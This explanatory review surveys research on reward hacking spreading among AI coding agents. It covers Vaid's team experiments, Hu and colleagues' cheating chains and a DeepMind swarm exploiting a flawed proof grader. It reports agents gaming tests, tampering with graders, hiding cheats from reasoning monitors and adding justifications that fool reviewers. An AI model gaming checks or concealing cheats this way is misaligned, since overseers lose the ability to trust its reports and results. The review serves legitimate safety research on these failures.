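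An agent could honestly either submit a correct program that failed the faulty test or stop and report that the task was impossible as specified. It could pass only by making its program give the wrong answer in the tested case or by interfering with the tests. The instructions forbade both ways of passing in every condition and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete a task. On closely related problems, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by replacing loose instructions with similarly strict ones that told it to stop and explain any flawed test.

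Each agent had its own copy of the task and up to 20 actions, such as reading a file, running the tests or submitting. Agents in teams could also open a shared record, a file listing the code that each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and as rejected if it didn't. The faulty test caused this check to accept cheats and reject correct programs.

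To count the cheats, Vaid first used a program to flag suspicious submissions. AI readers then examined every flagged submission and a random tenth of the rest, without knowing which condition each came from. Code counted as cheating if it singled out particular test inputs, adjusted a value just to satisfy a test, or changed the test file. A general formula that happened to fit all the tests counted as honest, so that an agent that had misread the problem would not be counted as cheating. The program's flags were right 78% of the time in the first experiment. Vaid then revised the program, and its flags were right at least 99.4% of the time in the next six.

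Vaid preregistered the predictions and analysis for each of the 17 experiments. The total of 20,111 agents is a count of submissions, so an agent that worked for several rounds counts once per round. A typical condition had 84 agents, with six attempts at each of 14 problems. The total is large, but about four-fifths of it (16,129) came from one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and it covers a small set of programming problems that all have the same kind of flaw.

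### Alone and in teams

Four of the 60 GPT-5.6 Luna agents that worked alone cheated (7%). Low rates seem normal for short problems like these. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of such problems, compared with 76% of tasks from larger software projects.

In teams of 4 or 16, the cheating rate was already 33% in the first round because one sentence in the instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, and 30 of 68 cheated (44%). After Vaid removed it from the instructions of agents in teams with an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated (6%). Being in a team therefore made little difference by itself. The apparent effect of a teammate's cheat depends heavily on whether it is measured against the baseline without the sentence (about 7%) or with it (44%).

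In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These figures seem to come from the live teams, where chance and the agents' own behaviour determined who saw a cheat, which makes the comparison less clean. If every agent had cheated independently at the first-round rate of 33%, more than 99% of the teams of 16 would have had a cheat in the record by the second round. The agents who saw only honest work must then have been mostly in small teams or working on problems where agents rarely cheated anyway. If they were working on such problems, part of the gap between 94% and 4% comes from the problems rather than from what the agents saw.

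A later experiment avoids this difficulty, because Vaid decided how many accepted cheats the record contained. There were 78 agents in each condition.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large, though for GPT-5.6 Luna it is 52 points instead of 90. One cheat produced most of the effect, and two more added 4 to 10 points. Many-shot jailbreaking, by comparison, needed hundreds of examples to overcome a trained refusal.

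Vaid also pooled ten comparisons, covering 1,779 agents, and found that an accepted cheat multiplied the odds of cheating (the probability of cheating divided by the probability of not cheating) by 119, with a 95% confidence interval from 72 to 197. In the table above, the factor was about 31 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 7 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The pooled figure is probably higher because many of its comparisons use a baseline of agents who had not read the acceptance sentence, and those agents cheated less. A second way of pooling gave a factor of 63, but it left out any model that never cheated in either condition.

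Claude Opus 5.5 was such a model. After seeing an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, which also shows that it understood the problem. The other four commercial models that Vaid compared with GPT-5.6 Luna were all from OpenAI, and they all cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, as did two small open-weight models. One Anthropic model is too little evidence to rank developers. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that an older Claude model often copied cheats, while GPT-5.5 almost never did.

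A small follow-up fits the result for Claude. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a small code project and asked two other Claude models to fix a failing test that no honest change to the program could satisfy. Neither model copied the cheat in any of the 200 runs. In the 80 runs where the old cheat was in the code they were working on, neither model removed it. Mawer concludes that agents learn to cheat more from a system's rules for accepting work than from old code. But the runs used only Claude models, so the result could equally reflect a difference between models.

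### Permission or method

Vaid considers whether agents copy the cheat because the "accepted" label acts as permission or because the working code beside it gives them a method. To test this, Vaid changed only how the record described the cheat. The word "rejected" should have stopped most of the copying if agents relied only on permission, and made no difference if they needed only a method.

Most agents copied the cheat when the record marked it as rejected, and nearly all copied it when the record marked it as accepted. Across these experiments, the odds of copying were 22 times as high when the cheat was accepted as when it was rejected, unlabelled, or accepted and later disallowed.

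The separate contributions are easier to see in the counts below, which come from three of Vaid's experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record and no acceptance sentence | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| The acceptance sentence alone | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label and no acceptance sentence | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| The cheat with its label, but no acceptance sentence | 68 of 84 (81%) |
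| The cheat with the acceptance sentence, but no labels | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| The cheat with both | 81 of 84 (96%) |

A bare cheat with nothing to suggest approval raised cheating from 6% to 64%. The acceptance sentence, which contains no method at all, raised it from 6% to 44%. In terms of odds, the cheat multiplied them by about 29 and the sentence by about 13. If the two acted independently, the odds with both should be

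(4 / 64) × 28.8 × 12.6 ≈ 22.7

which is a probability of 96%, the same as the observed rate. The match is partly luck, since the baseline rests on four cheats and the experiments did not necessarily use the same problems. But it does suggest that the demonstration and the information about acceptance each had an effect of their own.

The acceptance sentence, though, describes what the automatic check accepts and leaves the rule against cheating in place, so it is not clearly a form of permission. An agent could read it as a hint that the rule doesn't matter, or as information about how to succeed. Acting on the second reading is closer to ordinary reward hacking.

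It is also unclear whether the bare cheat taught the agents a skill they lacked. Thirty of 68 agents found a way to cheat without seeing an example, so GPT-5.6 Luna could often do it already. Asking agents outright to cheat would have shown how much of the remaining gap came from a lack of skill, but none of the 17 experiments did this. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code instead of copying the code it had seen. The cheat in the record may have drawn agents' attention to an option they knew about but would otherwise have passed over.

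A teammate's accepted cheat also shows what others in the team do, but this seems to matter less than the method or the official approval it shows. When the record presented an accepted cheat as a teammate's, 84 of 84 agents copied it. When the record presented the same cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 still did.

One result fits neither explanation well. Agents copied an accepted cheat written by another agent in 48 of 84 cases, but copied one written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84, although both cheats worked and came with approval. Perhaps the experimenters' versions looked more obviously like cheating, or perhaps a model more readily continues code that resembles its own. Something similar may have happened in the first experiment. There, showing agents a working cheat as an anonymous snippet raised cheating only from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60, and attributing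 it to an accepted teammate did not raise it further. Tests that use hand-written cheats could therefore underestimate how readily a model copies cheats written by other agents.

In one experiment, Vaid added a line to the accepted record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalised. Copying fell from 96% to 68%. Removing the labels altogether produced a smaller drop, so the line must have done more than cancel the approval. News of a penalty can have a strong effect by itself, as it did when Okamoto and colleagues told purchasing assistants that another company had been fined.

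Adding a note that the test was faulty roughly halved copying by GPT-4.1 (86% to 44%) and GPT-5.6 Terra (61% to 32%), but GPT-5.6 Luna's rate fell only from 95% to 81%. The note left both the approval and the working code in the record, so it isn't obvious why copying would fall if agents copied because the record gave them permission or showed them a method. A third possibility is that some agents took the acceptance as a sign that the test was right and their own reading of the problem was wrong, much as models in the COBALT experiments changed correct programs to fit wrong tests. The note would remove that reason to defer to the test. These rates count every submission that passed the faulty test, without the check by AI readers, so they may include some honest misreadings.

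Presenting the cheats as reference material did little to reduce cheating. Vaid wrote in a header that the record only described what teammates had done and was for information, but GPT-4.1 still cheated 80% of the time, compared with 86% without the header. In Liu and colleagues' tests of Gemini, presenting harmful answers as reference material removed nearly all of their effect. One important difference is that a teammate's code solves the agent's exact problem, while reckless financial advice doesn't help a model answer an unrelated question.

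Agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Written reasoning can leave out the real cause of a decision, so Vaid puts more weight on the label experiments. Vaid also trained a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise when Llama 3.1 8B had been told that cheating was permitted. On a scale where 0 is a model working alone and 1 is a model with explicit permission, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.61) and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35 (0.22 to 0.47). The intervals overlap a good deal, but the scores suggest that even an unlabelled cheat registers as something like partial permission, at least in this small model. This makes the two explanations harder to distinguish.

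Okamoto and colleagues provide better evidence that permission can be enough, using a task where models don't need to learn a method for breaking the rule. When purchasing assistants were told that a manager had authorised them to choose any supplier, compliance with the environmental rule fell to 0% in 15 of 48 combinations of model and penalty. But a manager's explicit authorisation is a much stronger form of permission than a label in a file.

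The experiments suggest that a visible cheat mainly prompts the model to do something it already can, and that approval makes it more likely to do so. Removing only the approval therefore leaves a lot of cheating.

### Reviewers and warnings

The automatic check could not tell a cheat from a correct program, so in one experiment Vaid replaced it with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agent saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, yet 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated.

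How much of this comes from seeing the cheat depends on which baseline is used. The rate is far above the 6% for agents with an empty record and no acceptance sentence, but below the 44% for agents who had read the sentence. The 6% baseline seems fairer, because when a reviewer made the decision, passing the visible tests no longer guaranteed acceptance.

If these agents had been learning how to get past oversight, they should have avoided this cheat, since the record showed that the reviewer had caught it. Copying it looks more like following an example, or fixating on the failing test, than like a strategy for fooling the reviewer. This is still a serious problem for developers, because the cheat kept spreading even after the reviewer rejected it. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might work better than labelling them, but Vaid leaves that to future research.

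Reviewers may also miss more cheats in realistic work. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on short problems like Vaid's, but only 42% to 65% in larger software projects. Each missed cheat would enter the record as accepted.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating under some conditions. When the record contained an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. The number fell to 18 when an honest teammate posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule. A chat message from the cheater recommending the cheat had no effect, and 53 of 84 agents cheated. In a related experiment with one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning, and 2 with two warnings.

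Most agents did not use the code after the warning, even though it was still there. This is evidence against the idea that agents will use any working method they are shown. Every agent already had the rule in its instructions, so the warning did not introduce it. The warning may have worked by identifying the fault, by repeating the rule close to the moment of decision, or by showing that a teammate objected.

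The same warning was much less effective when the cheat was labelled as accepted. 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Vaid says the warning works before a cheat is accepted and largely fails afterwards, but the experiment varied the label, not when the warning arrived. Vaid also suggests this as one reason why agents in a swarm doing mathematical research could not stop a cheat from spreading, even though some of them reported it to the others.

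Where the objection appeared may matter too. In the shared record, an honest agent left a note above its own code explaining why it had stopped. The note made little difference, with 78 of 84 agents cheating when it was present and 81 when it was absent. That record also marked the cheat as accepted, so the label may explain the weak effect as much as the note's location does.

Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests. This would prevent the false approval, and an agent has a much harder time fitting its program to a test it can't see.

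### Networks of 256 agents

In a team with one shared record, everybody can see a cheat at once. To test whether cheating can also spread from neighbour to neighbour, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw only the code that its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. The code had no labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents submitted correct programs.

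On one problem, cheating spread steadily. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

Network size does not explain this. In a separate experiment with an empty record, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of 7, and 2 of 159 cheated in teams of 256. But some of the cheating may have begun without an example. When agents saw six honest teammates whose correct programs had all failed, 14% cheated, even with no cheat to copy. As in the checklist experiment, evidence that honest work fails seems to lead some agents to choose a dishonest alternative. The networks contained many such failures, including those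 of the planted honest agents.

On the other problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule. Each agent worked on only one problem, so this does not show that agents who cheated on the first problem failed to carry the cheating over to the next. Each network had 191 agents that Vaid had not planted, and four such networks would produce almost exactly 3,055 submissions in four rounds. Apparently a cheat planted in these four networks did not spread.

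The rise to 30% therefore seems to rest on a single problem and about four networks with silent honest agents. It shows that one cheater can set off cheating well beyond its immediate neighbours, but gives little indication of how often that would happen. The comparison of network shapes is weaker still. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other, but Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect such a difference.

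All 12 networks also began with a planted cheat, as did most of the other experiments. But no cheat was planted in the live teams, where the acceptance sentence was enough to produce the first ones. Nobody knows how often a first cheat arises in teams of agents doing ordinary work.

### A new problem with an empty record

To test for transfer, Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated 70% of the time on the second, compared with 32% for agents whose record had been empty both times.

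Vaid describes this as cheating that generalises to new tasks, but the second task was also a programming problem with a faulty test. The agents had to adapt the cheat to a different program, but they did not have to find a new trick or get past a different overseer.

Although the second record was empty, the agent's context still held the teammate's cheat, its accepted label and, in most cases, presumably the agent's own cheat on the first problem. Any of these could have caused the higher rate, as could the agent's tendency to repeat its own behavior. The control group had a shorter context with no teammates' code in it. A control group whose first problem came with honest, accepted work would have been a closer match, but that would have needed a problem without a faulty test, since the automatic check rejected every correct program.

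The effect was much smaller when the conversation did not carry over. In another experiment, the first agent wrote notes, and a fresh agent then solved the second problem with only those notes. The fresh agent cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. With 168 agents in each condition, this 7-point gap is compatible with anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 17 points, so the notes may have passed on a weak tendency to cheat or none at all.

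We would expect this from in-context learning, because the fresh agent lacked the record that had affected the first one. Notes from one problem may leave out how a teammate passed a test on it, or that the system accepted the result. If the notes had included both the cheat and its label, they would have given the fresh agent much the same information as the shared record, and might have had a similar effect.

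## Cheating passed along chains of coding agents

Vaid's agents mostly saw cheats written for the problem they were working on. Hu and colleagues, most of them at Meta, asked whether a cheat spreads when every example comes from a different problem, and whether it keeps spreading after the agent that introduced it is gone. Both happened with some models. How far the cheat spread depended on its form and on how many of the problems the agents could solve honestly.

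### Where the cheat came from

The researchers began by training small open-weight models to cheat. They first trained the models on roughly 47,000 invented documents about the system that tests their code. The documents described ways to make the system pass incorrect programs and called these tricks misaligned. After some ordinary instruction training, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the models whenever the system reported a pass. All four models learned to cheat, although their instructions never mentioned cheating.

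The cheats came from two of these models, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder with 14 billion weights and a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion. Both cheats served the same purpose, but Qwen's looked like a reusable part of a project's testing tools, while Gemma's had no visible connection to the task.

Training changed the weights of the source models but not those of the fourteen target models that then saw their code, so anything new in the targets' behaviour came from the context. How the source came to cheat seems to matter little, because cheating spread to the targets at similar rates when the researchers told an ordinary Gemma model to cheat and to encourage others, instead of training it.

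The Gemma source also left the cheat out of its written reasoning in every confirmed case in the audit, and the Qwen source hid or disguised it in about 30%, though the reward didn't favour concealment. A monitor reading only the reasoning would have missed these cases. The audit covered only models trained to cheat, so it doesn't show whether the targets also learned to conceal cheating.

### Confirming a cheat

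A program can pass a flawed test system by being correct or by tricking the system, so Hu and colleagues ran each program through two graders. The lenient grader was the flawed system. The strict grader ran the program outside that system and compared its answers with the expected ones, which made the known tricks useless.

A submission counted as a confirmed cheat if it passed the lenient grader, failed the strict one, and contained one of three known tricks. Checking only for the tricks would have flagged some programs that were correct anyway or in which the trick never ran, and checking only for disagreement between the graders would have flagged programs that failed the strict grader for an unrelated reason. The researchers read 400 confirmed cheats and agreed with every label.

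That check shows that false alarms are rare, but not how many cheats the rule misses. Both graders used the same test cases, so a program that stored the expected answers would pass both and count as honest. The Qwen models did this during training, and stored answers accounted for most of their passes under the strict grader. The rates below therefore cover only one family of tricks.

### From one problem to another

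The researchers told each target that it belonged to a team with a library of solutions that had passed the automated grader. The target read three, five or ten of the source's solutions, then wrote a solution to a different problem. Its instructions did not forbid cheating. The researchers used 163 problems and ran each condition three times.

The table gives the rates of confirmed cheating when the context contained ten solutions. The last column covers only problems on which the target's first attempt failed, and gives the share on which it cheated in at least one later attempt.

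| Target | Qwen source | Gemma source | Qwen source, after a first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40.9% | 15.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 16.4% | 1.4% | 59.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% | 24.9% |

A good control supports the results in the first two columns. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with sources that had either read the documents or undergone reinforcement learning, but not both. These sources rarely cheated, and no target's cheating rate exceeded 2.1%. The story about the team and the layout of the examples were the same, so the cheats in the code must have caused most of the difference.

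More examples made a large difference to some targets and hardly any to others. With the Qwen source, Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 51.5% with three solutions to 84.9% with ten, while Claude Opus 5's rose only from 15.1% to 17.4%.

The cheating carried over to new problems, but the targets could reuse the tricks without adapting them. The tricks exploited the test system, which was the same for every problem. Vaid's agents, by contrast, had to write a new cheat to fit each faulty test.

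### Feedback after a failure

GPT-5.5 seemed almost unaffected by the source's code on its first attempts. But when an attempt failed, the target received the failure report and could revise its program for up to eight rounds, with the source's code still in context. During these revisions, GPT-5.5 cheated on 24.9% of the problems it had first failed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 19.2%.

Claude Opus 4.7 appears to cheat less in the last column because of how the researchers chose the problems. That column excludes problems the model had already passed by cheating on the first attempt.

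The rises are also hard to interpret because these rates are cumulative, like those in the checklist experiment. At 3.8% per attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would cheat at least once in eight independent attempts about 27% of the time. That is more often than it did, so repetition could explain its whole increase. At 0.4% per attempt, GPT-5.5 would reach only about 3%, so its increase looks more like a response to feedback. But the 0.4% is an average over all the problems, including the easy ones. If GPT-5.5 failed one problem in ten at first, and its few early cheats were all on similarly hard problems, its rate on those problems would have been about 4% per attempt, or about 28% over eight attempts. Fresh attempts at the failed problems, without the failure reports, would have shown whether repetition alone could explain the increases.

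Failure reports without bad examples had little effect on the models with comparison data. In a related experiment, an honest model wrote plans for the target models, which had up to 16 attempts with feedback. The Claude and Gemini targets cheated on at most 1% of problems. The experiment excluded GPT-5.5 because OpenAI's service filters blocked too many requests.

Whatever the mechanism, testing only first attempts would have misled developers about GPT-5.5. The experiment may also understate the problem, because each run ended at the first pass, before a habit could form. In Roth and colleagues' Wordle games, a model that had read the hidden answer once almost always read it again.

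### When cheating grows

Suppose the agents now form a chain. Each reads the previous agent's solutions, writes its own, and hands on only those that the lenient grader accepts. Hu and colleagues derived a condition under which a rare cheat becomes more common along such a chain.

Suppose a fraction *x* of the solutions one agent passes on are cheats, and the next agent reads *k* randomly chosen solutions before each attempt. If *x* is small, the chance that exactly one of those *k* solutions is a cheat is about *kx*, and the chance of two or more is negligible. Let θ be the probability that an agent cheats successfully after reading exactly one cheat. Then the probability that an attempt produces a new cheat is about *kx*θ.

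Only passing solutions travel further, so what matters is how many honest ones travel with the cheats. Let *u* be the probability that an attempt passes without a confirmed cheat when none of the examples is a cheat. While cheats remain rare, nearly all passing solutions are of this kind. The share of cheats that the next agent hands on is therefore about

*kx*θ / *u* = *R* × *x*, where *R* = *k*θ / *u*

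The propagation factor, *R*, works like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. Cheating fades if *R* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The derivation assumes that the probabilities stay the same along the chain and that agents cheat only after seeing a cheat.

Suppose an agent reads five solutions (*k* = 5) and cheats 6% of the time when one of them is a cheat (θ = 0.06), so *k*θ = 0.3. On problems it solves honestly 40% of the time, *R* is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. If 1% of the solutions are cheats at the start, the share falls to about 0.4% after three agents. On harder problems, which it solves honestly 20% of the time, *R* is 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5, and the share rises from 1% to about 3% after three agents.

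The agent is equally ready to copy a cheat in both cases. Cheating grows in the second case because fewer honest solutions pass, so cheats make up more of what the next agent reads. In practice, difficulty may also change θ, because an agent that can't solve a problem may be more ready to copy a cheat.

### The observed chains

The researchers placed a chain of six agents after one of the two sources, with every agent in a chain running on the same model. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally reduced the share of cheats. The researchers then kept only the problems that the model, working normally, solved in at most four of eight attempts. Cheating persisted in several chains on these harder problems. With the Qwen source, it stayed common among Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 agents. With the Gemma source, it grew substantially among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents.

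The cheat also changed as it passed along the Gemini chains. The Gemma source had usually submitted the trick alone, but later agents placed it inside normal-looking code and added comments to justify it. These comments became more frequent along the chain, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored them as increasingly persuasive. This could have happened without any agent trying to persuade. If agents are more likely to copy a cheat that comes with a good excuse, such excuses will become more common along the chain.

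By the sixth agent, the cheat spread much more easily to other models. With ten examples, Qwen3 235B cheated 87.1% of the time after reading the sixth agent's code, compared with 15.6% after reading code from the Gemma source. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 18.6% to 43.8%. GPT-5.5 still cheated only 1.4% of the time on first attempts.

Estimates of *R* fit these results if the justifications are taken into account. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, *R* was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the cheat came with a justification and below 1 when it did not. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the full set of problems, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets, *R* was below 1 with or without a justification, and cheating faded in all these chains.

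This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the justifications, because solutions with and without them may have differed in other ways, such as how much real code surrounded the trick. Vaid kept the cheat fixed and changed only its label. The equivalent here would be to delete the comments and leave the code unchanged.

The evidence that honest work limits cheating is stronger, because Hu and colleagues varied the amount of honest work directly. They replaced some of the agents' attempts in the Gemini chains with correct solutions and calculated that cheating should stop growing when these made up about 53% of the candidates. Cheating grew when they added none, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. At 69%, all three chains had stopped passing on cheats by the third agent. In the invented case where *R* is 1.5, replacing one attempt in eleven would be enough to lower *R*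 to 1.

Ideas seem to spread past the first agent less easily than code does. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a simulated coding team a belief, such as devotion to whales or to AI supremacy, and told it to spread the belief through messages. When that agent could reach the rest of the team only through a single colleague, the belief usually did not get past that colleague, who had to adopt it and then choose to promote it. In Hu and colleagues' chains, no agent had to promote anything, because every passing solution automatically became a possible example for the next agent.

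### Plans and shared memory

Cheating can also pass between agents with different jobs. Hu and colleagues had the two sources write plans in ordinary language for the targets to turn into programs. The sources had learned in training to cheat only in code, but the Qwen source told the target to trick the test system in about 70% of its plans, and the Gemma source did so in 31%. The Qwen source nearly always did this openly, while the Gemma source disguised the trick as a legitimate step in about a third of its dishonest plans.

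In another experiment, the source and the target solved the same series of twelve problems. After each problem, a shared memory stored both agents' programs and the lenient grader's verdicts, and the target could consult this memory later. The table shows how often targets cheated through each route with the Qwen source.

| Target | One attempt from a plan | Repeated attempts, with revised plans | Shared memory |
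|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.0% | 40.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.3% | 19.4% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 13.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 10.0% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.4% | 10.4% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 11.1% |

Llama 3.3 70B never copied the Qwen source's cheat from code on a first attempt, and did so on only about 1% of problems after a failure. Yet it cheated more than any other target when a plan called for it. It could evidently write the cheat, so it may have copied so rarely from code because it didn't notice the trick there or didn't see a use for it. Claude Opus 4.7 did the reverse, copying readily from code but much less often from plans that mostly stated the dishonest purpose.

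The plans are poor evidence of learning from examples alone, because the target was told to implement them and may only have been obeying when it wrote a program that followed a dishonest plan. The shared-memory result is more relevant, since the target was free to ignore the memory.

Cheating was less common with shared memory than with ten of the source's solutions in the context. The memory started empty and also held the target's own work, so honest solutions may again have diluted the cheats. The improved cheat from the Gemini chain was again more successful, reaching 61.3% in Qwen3 235B and 38.7% in Claude Opus 4.7. A team shared these memories, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a single agent keeps notes for itself.

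A cheating agent can also gain influence over agents that never copy it. Several models, acting as coordinators that could see each agent's record of passes, assigned more problems to the cheating source than to an honest version of it. In another experiment, a model combined four candidate programs into one final answer. With the Qwen source, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a cheat 34.5% of the time when the source's cheat had passed and no honest program had, but only 0.5% of the time when at least one honest program had passed too.

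### Code review

Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of review on programs written from the Qwen source's plans. In self-review, the target had to check whether its own program really solved the problem and rewrite it if not. This reduced cheating in every target tested, but most still cheated sometimes.

Having a separate model review each program and accept or reject it worked better. Most reviewers blocked most of the cheats, and when rejected programs were sent back for revision, several reviewers reduced the rate of delivered cheats to zero or nearly zero. Most reviewers accepted more cheats when told that the program had passed the automated tests, a result the cheat had falsified. With that information, they also generally accepted more cheats from commercial models than from open-weight ones.

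Strictness had a price. Even the reviewers that let through almost no cheats rejected some programs that the researchers had checked by hand and found to be genuine solutions. Besides wasting work, false rejections can help cheating spread. Let *a* be the share of cheats that a reviewer accepts and *b* the share of honest passing solutions it accepts. If the next agent sees only accepted work, the propagation factor becomes

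*R* × *a* / *b*

When *R* is 3.40, as in the Gemini chains, a reviewer that accepts 20% of cheats and 80% of honest solutions lowers the factor to 0.85, so cheating declines. If the reviewer still accepts 20% of cheats but only 50% of honest solutions, the factor is 1.36 and cheating grows.

The formula assumes that rejected programs are removed from the record. In Vaid's experiment with an AI reviewer, the rejected programs stayed there, and a third of the agents that came next cheated. Hu and colleagues' analysis suggests that removing them would help, but nobody has yet tested a reviewer inside one of these chains.

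Warning agents in advance takes less effort than a review. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, a brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune to the beliefs studied. A warning may be less effective against cheating, since all of Vaid's agents had an explicit rule and many broke it.

### Why the models rank differently

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 was among the most easily influenced models and GPT-5.5 was among the least. Vaid found the reverse pattern, with Claude Opus 5.5 never cheating and every OpenAI model copying. The two studies had no target model in common, so some of this reversal may reflect differences between generations. Claude Opus 5 already copied far less than Opus 4.7. OpenAI's models may have changed in the opposite direction. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI, detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol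 than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Vaid's OpenAI models included Sol and two others from the GPT-5.6 family.

The models also had very different reasons to cheat in these studies. GPT-5.5 is a strong programmer and has little reason to cheat on problems it can solve. Its higher rate of cheating after failures fits this explanation. In Vaid's problems, no correct program could pass, so even a strong programmer had no honest way to succeed. In the propagation factor, *u* was zero, and no accepted honest solutions diluted the cheats.

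Willingness to cheat depends on the rules as well as the model. Vaid's agents had a clear rule against cheating and permission to stop and explain, while Hu and colleagues' targets had neither. Claude Opus 4.7 might have behaved better if its instructions had forbidden tampering with the tests, or if it could have reported that it was stuck.

The two studies also counted different things as cheating. In Vaid's study, the main kind of cheat is a program written to give the wrong answer that a faulty test expects. Under Hu and colleagues' rule, a program that stored the expected answers would count as honest. GPT-5.5's 0.4% therefore doesn't show whether it would copy the kind of cheat Vaid studied.

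How a trick looked had a large effect even within Hu and colleagues' study. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the trick that resembled testing equipment more than four times as often as the one that looked out of place. A model could have mistaken the first for a team convention. Vaid's agents were less likely to make that mistake, because their instructions named the forbidden behaviour.

Model rankings also shift on tasks unrelated to code. In Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment, overall compliance across conditions ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model, and neither benchmark scores nor developers' accounts of their training predicted how often a model would comply. When the environmental rule was an order backed by a small fine, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 100% of the time and Mistral Small 84%. When the prompt only mentioned that the regulation existed, with no fine, Grok's compliance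 fell to 60%, below Mistral's 72%.

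## Two unplanned cases: a research swarm and agents with a message board

Vaid and Hu and colleagues set out to study cheating, and they supplied the first cheat in most of their experiments. In two cases from 2026, nobody supplied one. Google DeepMind agents working on mathematics began using fake proofs to pass a flawed grader. At OpenAI, agents that were meant to work alone found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company.

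### One exploit among a hundred agents

To see how a large group of agents would collaborate, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind gave 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 71 mathematical conjectures, written in a language that lets a computer check proofs. The problems ranged from simple ones to unsolved conjectures, according to Clark's newsletter issue *Import AI 472*, which quotes the study at length. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof that passed the grader. Their instructions forbade any attempt to bypass the checking and warned that cheats would earn no credit.

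The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had solved 37 problems honestly. Then a fault in the grader blocked a submission from an agent called prover-theta. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the agent worked around this fault and then noticed a more serious one that let it pass off a trivially true statement as the conjecture. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

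Nine agents ignored the rule against cheating, and five refused at first but later cheated. Another 24 refused and objected, while 62 never noticed what was happening. The 14% that cheated were responsible for two or three problems each, which together made up nearly half of the problem set.

That 14% is a poor measure of how willing the agents were to cheat, because most of them never saw the exploit. Of the 38 that did, 37% cheated. Even this may be too low, because the problems ran out quickly and some agents may have had none left to cheat on. One objector, prover-rho, privately confirmed that the exploit worked and declined to use it. But when it posted a public warning, it wrote that every problem was already gone, so by then it had nothing to gain by cheating. Neither Clark nor The Next Web separates the objectors that passed up a chance to cheat from those that found out too late.

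### What the library added

Prover-theta found the exploit without an example, after a failed submission, much as the models in the checklist experiment discovered false reporting. The other agents could find it in the library. Some that looked there for good technique found the fake proofs, worked out why they passed, and copied the method into their own notes.

The context may have taught the agents a method here, rather than only bringing out a habit they already had. A hundred agents had worked for almost an hour before one found the flaw in the grader. But they had been solving the easier problems during that hour, so they had less reason to look for flaws. Others might soon have found it independently.

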